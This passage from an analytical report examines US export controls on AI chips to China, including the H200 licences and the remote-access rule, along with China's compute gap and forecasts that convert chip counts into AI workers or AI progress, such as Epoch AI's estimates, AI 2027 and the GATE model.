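The government then loosened controls on a much stronger chip. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Applications to export these chips to China had faced a presumption of denial. Officials now review applications case by case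 for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes (6.5 TB) per second. DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (TB per second) | Below both ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 (unconfirmed) | Yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Yes |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 8.0 | No |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 8.0 | No |

Because a chip has to stay below both ceilings, a manufacturer can't repeat the H20 design with Blackwell's memory. Even if the chip's arithmetic were slow, its 8 TB per second of bandwidth would put it over the limit.

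However, the bandwidth ceiling covers only DRAM, and some inference chips keep their data in SRAM, a faster type of memory built into the chip. Groq's LPU moves 150 TB per second this way, far above the ceiling, but none of it is DRAM bandwidth, so only the TPP ceiling would limit such a design. The January policy also applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so it does not ease exports of new designs of this kind.

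Exporters must also report the chip's memory capacity, link bandwidth and peak power, and an independent American laboratory must check the technical specifications before each shipment. The agency therefore collects most of the hardware data it would need to estimate a chip's inference performance, but it caps only two of the figures.

The rule also limits shipments of each product to China, measured in total TPP, to half of what US customers have received for domestic use. The limit is set separately for each product, so it would be the same if measured in chips or total bandwidth, since every H200, for example, has the same TPP and bandwidth.

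The cap limits how much the policy could add to China's total. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that H200 shipments to China could reach 1 million, slightly more than ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese-made chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Under the cap, China could receive that many only if American customers had received 6 million. ChinaTalk left China's H200 and MI325X orders out of its estimate because they were still unconfirmed at the time.

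### Limits on rented chips

These limits mostly did not cover the largest part of ChinaTalk's estimate, the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. A Chinese company's subsidiary already needed a licence to buy advanced chips in another country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). But a Chinese developer could rent the same chips from a non-Chinese owner.

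On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this gap. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", or about 750 H100s or H200s. The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones.

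The new limit doesn't account for memory. It permits about 760 H200s, by the TPP figures above, or 200 GB300s. The H200s would have more than twice the total memory bandwidth, but on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index the GB300s could serve about twice as many AI agents.

The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the department doesn't consider these systems the same national security threat. But the same chips can often run language models, so enforcement depends on knowing what a data centre does with its chips, which an inventory alone wouldn't show.

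Five countries with a higher risk of diversion to China (Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil) also face new licence requirements, with exceptions for chips going to some American companies. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and which would have capped the total TPP that many countries could import.

The November rule could reduce China's supply more than further limiting direct sales would, since rented chips make up over a third of ChinaTalk's total. Its effect was still unknown in December 2026. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, so the deadline falls in mid-February 2027 at the earliest. The Commerce Department says it wants controls on remote access to match those on physical access, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce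 Department moves to curb remote access*. Trump said the same day that selling less advanced chips was "a good thing".

Observers disagree about how useful rented chips are for training. ChinaTalk argues that delays over long distances probably rule out large training runs. A reader replied that distance shouldn't be a barrier and that legal limits on sending Chinese users' data abroad probably matter more. The reader's point about distance is more convincing, because chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. The Korea Times also reports that Chinese companies use overseas data centres to train models.

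### The case that totals understate China's capacity

A large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, but inference is easier to divide. Each copy of a model needs only one server or a few linked racks, so a company can spread its users across many smaller sites. Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's compute, which is a serious handicap for training in one place. But 14 sites the size of Horinger could together run about as much inference as Colossus 2 if their chips performed equally well per H100-equivalent.

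TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI's projection for a new building at Horinger implies that each 950DT counts as about 0.49 H100-equivalents, so DeepSeek's chips would add about 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek could also move inference off its Nvidia chips to free more of them for training, but the national total wouldn't show that benefit.

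Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training runs. The operator of the Ulanqab site, which uses Huawei chips, has said it handles requests related to training. These examples show that Chinese chips work for some large-scale jobs, but they don't show how many tokens the chips produce or how often training runs fail.

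### The case that the real gap is larger

Shortages of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) weaken the argument that China can rely on inference. H20s have plenty of bandwidth, but China bought most of its stock before April 2025. New Chinese chips need HBM, and China can't yet make enough of it.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% in 2028 without foreign memory. It projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which together make a gap of about 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

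The 2026 estimates are harder to reconcile. If Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and nearly three times as much compute per gigabyte, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's. That is consistent with the Council on Foreign Relations' claim that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's, but it is far below the 4% in Epoch AI's summary. Imported memory may explain the difference. Under either estimate, Huawei won't soon replace the chips China can no longer buy.

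China's national total counts both domestic and smuggled chips at their full peak speed, but software problems make the country's chips less useful. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable" and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. ChinaTalk adds that nobody has independently established whether Huawei's chips reach their advertised speeds, and that Nvidia won't repair large clusters of smuggled chips.

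Some of the planned capacity may also be missing. A new building at Horinger can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, but Epoch AI counts only 76,000, because operators have filled about 76% of the racks in the area. Press reports in 2025 described newly built Chinese data centres with few customers. A national total that includes unused chips overstates current work, but unlike empty racks, those chips give China a reserve if better software or more demand makes them worth running.

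### Compute and the lag of Chinese models

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the best American ones despite the compute gap. A Huawei executive quoted by Geopolitechs claims that Chinese models rival American ones and that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the export controls, though Huawei has an interest in saying so. The Council on Foreign Relations still sees a gap and expects that more H200s would help close it.

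A small lag doesn't prove that the chip totals are wrong. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's training compute would be only about 17 months behind in compute. Better algorithms or training on the outputs of stronger models could shorten the lag. A developer can also put more of its chips into one training run and serve fewer customers.

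The shortage should therefore affect the volume of work more than the capability of the best model. ChinaTalk estimates that all the compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025 was only about 1.6 times what OpenAI alone used. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This suggests a large gap in volume, but revenue is a rough measure because Chinese companies may charge less per token and other companies can run their open models without paying them.

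## Forecasts that turn compute into AI workers or AI progress

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Forecasters use such numbers to judge how soon AI could change employment, economic growth or AI research itself. Other forecasts use compute to predict how capable AI systems will become, without estimating a number of workers. Both kinds of forecast depend on how developers divide their chips and on efficiency factors that change every year.

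### From chips to digital workers

The number of AI workers comes from a short chain of factors:

AI workers = chips × share used for inference × tokens per chip per day ÷ tokens per worker per day

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* starts from 1.1 million H100-equivalents and assigns 44% of them, about 480,000, to inference. These chips perform around 10²⁵ FLOP a day at 5% to 30% of their peak speed. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could then process between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

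Usage figures gave a similar result. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day at the time. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for companies that build on OpenAI's models brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

It is much harder to say how many tokens equal a day of human work. The table shows three ways to do it.

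| Basis of comparison | One worker's day | AI workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought, 380 words per minute | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Computation in a human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 100,000 |

The middle row relies on tests by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and Epoch AI multiplied this by eight to estimate the tokens needed for a working day. The estimate of 7 million combines the first two rows. Some earlier forecasts used the brain method, which gives a far lower number.

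Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) describe the brain figure as about 500 times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate, which would fit 50 million workers better than 7 million. Their abstract also gives "tens of millions". They may have lowered the median without changing these passages, and either number is well inside the interval.

An independent calculation gives a result near the bottom of the middle row. Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that, on tasks models already solve, an H100 does about an hour of expert work in half an hour. OpenAI's 480,000 inference chips would then do 960,000 hours of work every hour, the same amount as 2.9 million people working eight-hour days.

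The calculation from FLOP also counts tokens the same whether the model reads or writes them. If a model reads eight tokens for each one it writes, only a ninth of the tokens it processes are output. Comparing all of these tokens with human thought would then overstate the number of workers, unless the low utilisation figure already accounts for this.

### Copies and speed in AI 2027

AI 2027 makes a similar conversion for a leading company in 2027, but uses memory bandwidth instead of FLOP because its agents spend most of their time on decode. The company uses 6% of its compute to run AI researchers. This is enough to run 300,000 copies of a model at 230 tokens per second each in the first quarter, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each by the fourth quarter.

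The calculation assumes a specialised inference chip that the company designs itself, with 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and 720 TB per second of bandwidth. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB. After a reserve for other uses, about 11 TB is left for KV caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of text each. Together, the parameters and caches take up 16 TB, so each copy runs at 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second. A thousand such chips run 440,000 copies.

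The company could also spread each model over ten chips and serve only ten copies at a time on each group of ten. Each copy would then run 30 times faster, at 1,350 tokens per second, but the thousand chips would run only 1,000 copies, a 440-fold drop. Total output would fall from about 20 million to 1.4 million tokens per second. The number of copies therefore means little without their speed.

The budget's memory bandwidth also depends on the inference chip. The company's research budget of 400,000 H100-equivalents in early 2027 has the memory bandwidth of 800,000 H100s only because the new chip has a high ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic speed. With Nvidia's B200s, the same budget would provide the bandwidth of about 350,000 H100s.

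AI 2027's copies and Epoch AI's workers are different units. In the first quarter, the 300,000 copies produce 69 million tokens per second, or 6 trillion a day. By Epoch AI's conversions, that output equals the work of 25 million people if based on the speed of human thought, or 0.7 to 7.5 million people if based on how many tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks.

### Which assumptions matter most

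The next table varies one factor at a time in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. The range for the inference share comes from the invented company in the section on how developers divide their computing, and the other ranges come from Epoch AI.

| Assumption | Range | Highest result ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's H100-equivalents | 0.8 to 1.4 million | 1.8 |
| Share used for inference | 27% to 70% | 2.6 |
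| Utilisation | 5% to 30% | 6 |
| FLOP per token | 100 to 600 billion | 6 |
| Tokens per working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 |

The chip count is the most accurately known factor in these forecasts and adds the least uncertainty. The number of tokens in a day's work adds the most, and few people have measured it. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* reaches the same conclusion about electricity demand, where tokens per unit of useful work are also poorly known.

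The same problem affects world totals. Epoch AI's estimates for all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips range from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on how much text the model reads. Dividing these totals by 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI treats as about the slowest speed users find acceptable, gives the number of agents that could run at once.

| Input tokens per request | Agents at 35 tokens per second | Workers at 240,000 tokens a day | Workers at 8 million tokens a day |
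|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 570 million | 7.2 billion | 216 million |
| 25,000 | 170 million | 2.2 billion | 65 million |
| 128,000 | 14 million | 180 million | 5.4 million |

All the numbers are for identical chips running Kimi K2.6, yet the highest worker count is about 1,300 times the lowest. Agents on long tasks tend to read a lot of text, so the bottom row is probably closer to office work than the top one, although reusing KV caches would raise its worker count. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well on the Epoch Capabilities Index as GPT-5 did in August 2025, so these agents would be well behind the best systems of 2026.

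### Why an agent is not a worker

An agent in these tables is a stream of tokens. At 35 tokens per second, it writes about 1,600 words a minute, four times Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought, and it can run around the clock. By that measure, one agent equals more than 12 people. But if a person's day of work takes 8 million tokens, the agent needs 63 hours to do it and equals about 0.4 of a person.

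Agents also fail at some tasks. METR's main measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that current frontier models do tasks of that length for about 3% of what a person would cost. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success costs about 6% of what a person would. Checking which attempts succeeded may cost more than the attempts themselves.

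People also have to supervise the work. More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour agent tasks at OpenAI over a six-month period needed human intervention, according to company figures relayed by the investor Tunguz. He reports that a 40-fold rise in compute spending brought only three times as many hours of work. If that is right, a forecast that assumes a fixed number of tokens per worker would have overstated the growth in work more than tenfold.

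Even if each agent needed only one minute of human attention per hour, the 570 million agents in the top row, running around the clock, would need 28 million full-time supervisors. That is almost as many as the roughly 30 million software engineers in the world.

AI agents still can't do many jobs, however many agents there are. Epoch AI limits its estimate to tasks that AI systems can already perform, and says it doesn't mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. Yet in the summary of an October 2026 article, Epoch AI says the compute buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and in the title it asks whether there is work for them. These agent counts are upper limits set by hardware, and demand for what agents can do may be much lower.

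### Effective compute and the GATE model

Forecasts of AI progress usually convert chips into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the FLOP, each chip counts as two. Studies cited in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, found that the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, the effective compute from the same chips grows 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year.

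In GATE, effective compute C changes over time as

dC/dt = C × (growth rate of software efficiency) − δC + I × H × S

where δ is the share of chips that wear out or become obsolete each year, I is investment in new chips, H is the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware buys, and S is software efficiency. Better software raises the value of every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only as companies buy it. GATE's authors cite an estimate of about 30% a year for δ.

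The effective compute that goes into training accumulates in a single largest training run, C_T. Inference can then extend what the trained model can do:

capability = C_T × ι^(1/m)

Here ι is the inference compute per task, as a multiple of the minimum, and m is the exchange rate between training and inference compute, which Villalobos and Atkinson's work puts between 1 and 2. For example, with m = 2, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given 100 times the minimum inference compute is as capable as one trained with 10³¹ FLOP and given the minimum. GATE caps ι, so a small model can't reach every level of ability by running longer.

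The share of the economy's tasks that AI can automate rises linearly with the logarithm of capability, from a starting value to 100%. If, for illustration, AI can automate 10% of tasks at 10²⁸ FLOP and all of them at 10³⁴, each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points. The model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP could then automate 40% of tasks at the minimum inference budget and 55% with the hundredfold budget.

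Using the extra 15 points takes a lot of inference compute. GATE calculates the number of digital workers on a task by dividing the inference compute assigned to it by the compute one worker needs. If a task would normally require ten times the training compute, each worker on it needs 10^m times as much inference compute. With m = 2, the same chips support only a hundredth as many workers.

GATE doesn't take the split between training and inference as given. It calculates what an ideal planner would choose to maximise people's consumption over time, subject to

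training compute + inference compute for all tasks ≤ total effective compute

More training widens the range of tasks AI can do and reduces the compute needed to run the hardest ones. More inference puts more digital workers on the tasks AI can already do. The planner compares the two at every point in time.

Extra AI workers bring diminishing returns because tasks in GATE complement each other. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (how easily more of one makes up for less of another) is 0.5. Even an unlimited supply of AI workers would then raise the economy's total labour input just twofold if people couldn't change jobs, or fourfold if they all moved to the remaining tasks. After that, another billion AI workers would add almost nothing until AI could do more tasks.

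The model leaves out the supply of data and treats algorithmic progress as one number, although an improvement may help large training runs more than small ones. It also solves for a single planner's best outcome, while real developers compete for customers and can't know the returns on training in advance.

### When customers and researchers compete for chips

GATE's compute budget covers training and inference but not experiments. In the model, research spending improves software without taking chips from either. In practice, experiments probably take most of a developer's research compute, so serving more customers can slow the search for better algorithms as well as the next training run.

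If the share of compute used for research and training falls and then stabilizes, growth in research compute slows only temporarily. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If a developer's compute grows threefold a year and the share for research and training falls from 50% to 25% over two years, research compute grows 2.1-fold a year during that period and threefold a year once the share is stable. It then stays about eight months behind where it would have been, because total compute takes that long to double.

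This leaves out revenue from customers. If that revenue pays for chips the developer couldn't otherwise afford, research may get more compute even as its share of the total falls. Chip supply is another limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that the total buildout would have to accelerate for scaling to continue, although capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

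Developers can also use inference to speed up their own research by running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier labs employ about 10,000 people in total. Its median estimate is that 10,000 digital workers would use only 0.14% of OpenAI's 2025 inference chips, or about 700 H100-equivalents. At the least favorable end of its interval, they would use 2.5%. The supply of chips for running agents is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to automating AI research.

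The agents' ability is a more serious issue. AI cannot yet automate AI research, according to the subtitle of an October 2026 article from Epoch AI. *Counting AGIs*, an earlier attempt to count human-level AI researchers, argued that thousands or tens of thousands of them should speed up progress substantially. It also listed scenarios in which progress would not be self-reinforcing, such as AI ability levelling off around human level.

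The need for experiments also makes it hard to convert a count of AI workers into AI progress. In AI 2027, the share of compute for running AI researchers stays at 6% because using more would leave too little for the experiments they design, which take 35% by the end of 2027. If research output is L^a × E^(1−a), where L is the agents' work and E is experiment compute, this 6-to-35 split is optimal when a is about 0.15. Ten times as many agents would then raise output by only about 40%, while ten times the experiment compute would raise it sevenfold.

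AI 2027 forecasts that research will accelerate from 4 times to 2,000 times its normal speed during 2027. Over the same period, the agents' total token output grows 3.7-fold and experiment compute grows 5.4-fold. Most of the 500-fold acceleration therefore comes from the assumption that the agents become far more capable than people, and only a small part comes from having more chips.

### How fast the conversion factors change

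A forecast that starts from chips also needs an estimate of how fast the software running on them improves. Published estimates differ widely, largely because they measure different things.

| What changes | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute for a fixed benchmark score | Falls 1.7- to 2.5-fold |
| Average price per token, adjusted for quality | Falls 1.7-fold |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | Falls 5- to 10-fold |
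| Part of that fall due to better algorithms | About 3-fold |
| Cost of completing a task, cheapest system | Falls about 13-fold |
| Cost of running frontier models on a benchmark | Rises 3- to 18-fold |

The third, fourth and last rows come from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by token prices at the time, then estimated how the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can host, so competition keeps prices close to cost, and then divided out the falling price of hardware.

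A total in H100-equivalents already includes the gains from faster chips, so a forecaster who multiplies it by a 5- to 10-fold fall in price counts hardware progress twice and treats shrinking profit margins as efficiency. The threefold figure for algorithms is the right multiplier, but it is uncertain. In an earlier analysis of token prices, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated that inference efficiency improves 3- to 10-fold a year, which compounds to between 27-fold and 1,000-fold over three years. They also found that prices for input tokens fell almost twice as fast as those for output tokens, which agents and reinforcement learning use heavily.

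Frontier models became more expensive to run on benchmarks because developers built larger models that reason for longer, even as the price of a given level of performance fell. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress coincided with higher inference spending. A forecast of AI workers that applies the falling price to the best available model would therefore wrongly predict that running the best model gets cheaper.

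Redwood Research offers a less worrying explanation for rising costs: models now complete longer tasks. Relative to human wages, the cost hasn't increased. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. Tokens per task should therefore keep rising at the frontier, even if tokens per hour of human work don't.

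*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the smallest price decline in the table. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on public benchmarks, and finds that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Nearly all of the decline came when new models entered the market, and that price did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu's index averages over all models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best value at each level of performance.

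Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task has fallen, but this is only weak evidence that it stayed flat. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from mid-2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold annual fall, so they can't test that estimate. Forecasts of AI workers depend on how fast this price falls, and the two best attempts to measure that disagree or can't be compared.

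### Token demand and supply

A forecast of AI workers also assumes that someone will pay for them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. It based the demand figure on the number of tokens processed by Google and by all providers combined. The worldwide total was about 5 billion tokens per second, including input tokens.

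Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use. Reports suggested that employees at Meta used about 1 million output tokens a day, and that some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

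The table shows when demand would overtake the supply from Blackwell chips if both kept growing at these rates from the same date.

| Demand (output tokens per second) | Supply with 8,000 input tokens (20 billion) | Supply with 128,000 input tokens (500 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | After 4.3 years | After 10 months |
| 4 billion | After 18 months | Already |

Supply may also grow faster than 3.4-fold. At the one-year rate of 4.6-fold for agent workloads, the longest time in the table would be almost six years.

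Epoch AI warns that nobody knows the size of the models behind the demand figures, and that prices changed during the period. Google's total probably includes many short search summaries. A more basic problem is that the tenfold growth is in tokens that companies actually served, so supply must have kept up through smaller models, more efficient software or previously idle chips. The gap between tenfold and 3.4-fold growth is therefore a sign that large models will become scarce and expensive, and that many users will move to smaller ones. It doesn't show that the number of tokens will stop growing, or that the amount of useful work grows tenfold.

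### What happens when the inference share changes

Rough counts of AI workers remain useful when the inference share changes. Raising the share from 27% to 70% multiplies the result by 2.6, which is small compared with an interval that spans a factor of 750. It would still be reasonable to forecast that OpenAI could run "millions" of digital workers on suitable tasks, but not to give 7 million as a precise number. The claim that a developer could run more AI researchers than it has human ones is even safer, because running that many takes so few chips.

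If inference took a larger share of compute, the largest training runs would still reach their forecast sizes, but later. AI 2027 projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year and that training runs will take 40% of it until 2027. If customer demand halved that share, each run would come about seven months late. A forecaster who extrapolated the growth of training runs from the years when the share was falling would make a larger error, by treating a one-time change as a lasting slowdown.

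AI 2027's forecast for the end of 2027 is more fragile. In it, the share of compute for outside users falls from 33% in 2024 to 13%, which frees chips for research. Anthropic's customer share has moved in that direction, but OpenAI's inference share rose in 2025. If the company in the scenario kept using 33% of its compute to serve customers and took the difference from experiments, experiments would get 15% instead of 35%. That would cut compute for experiments, the main limit on research in the scenario, by more than half.

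Forecasts that infer capability from training compute alone fail when developers use more inference compute on each task. Under GATE's exchange rates, a hundredfold increase in inference compute per task raises capability as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in training compute, on tasks that allow this substitution. If the same chips instead serve more users with the same compute per task, capability doesn't change and the forecasts still hold.

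GATE calculates the inference share, so users can't simply enter a changed observed share as an assumption. If developers' actual division of compute stays far from the one the model's planner chooses, GATE's dates for automation become less credible, even if its estimate of total effective compute is correct.
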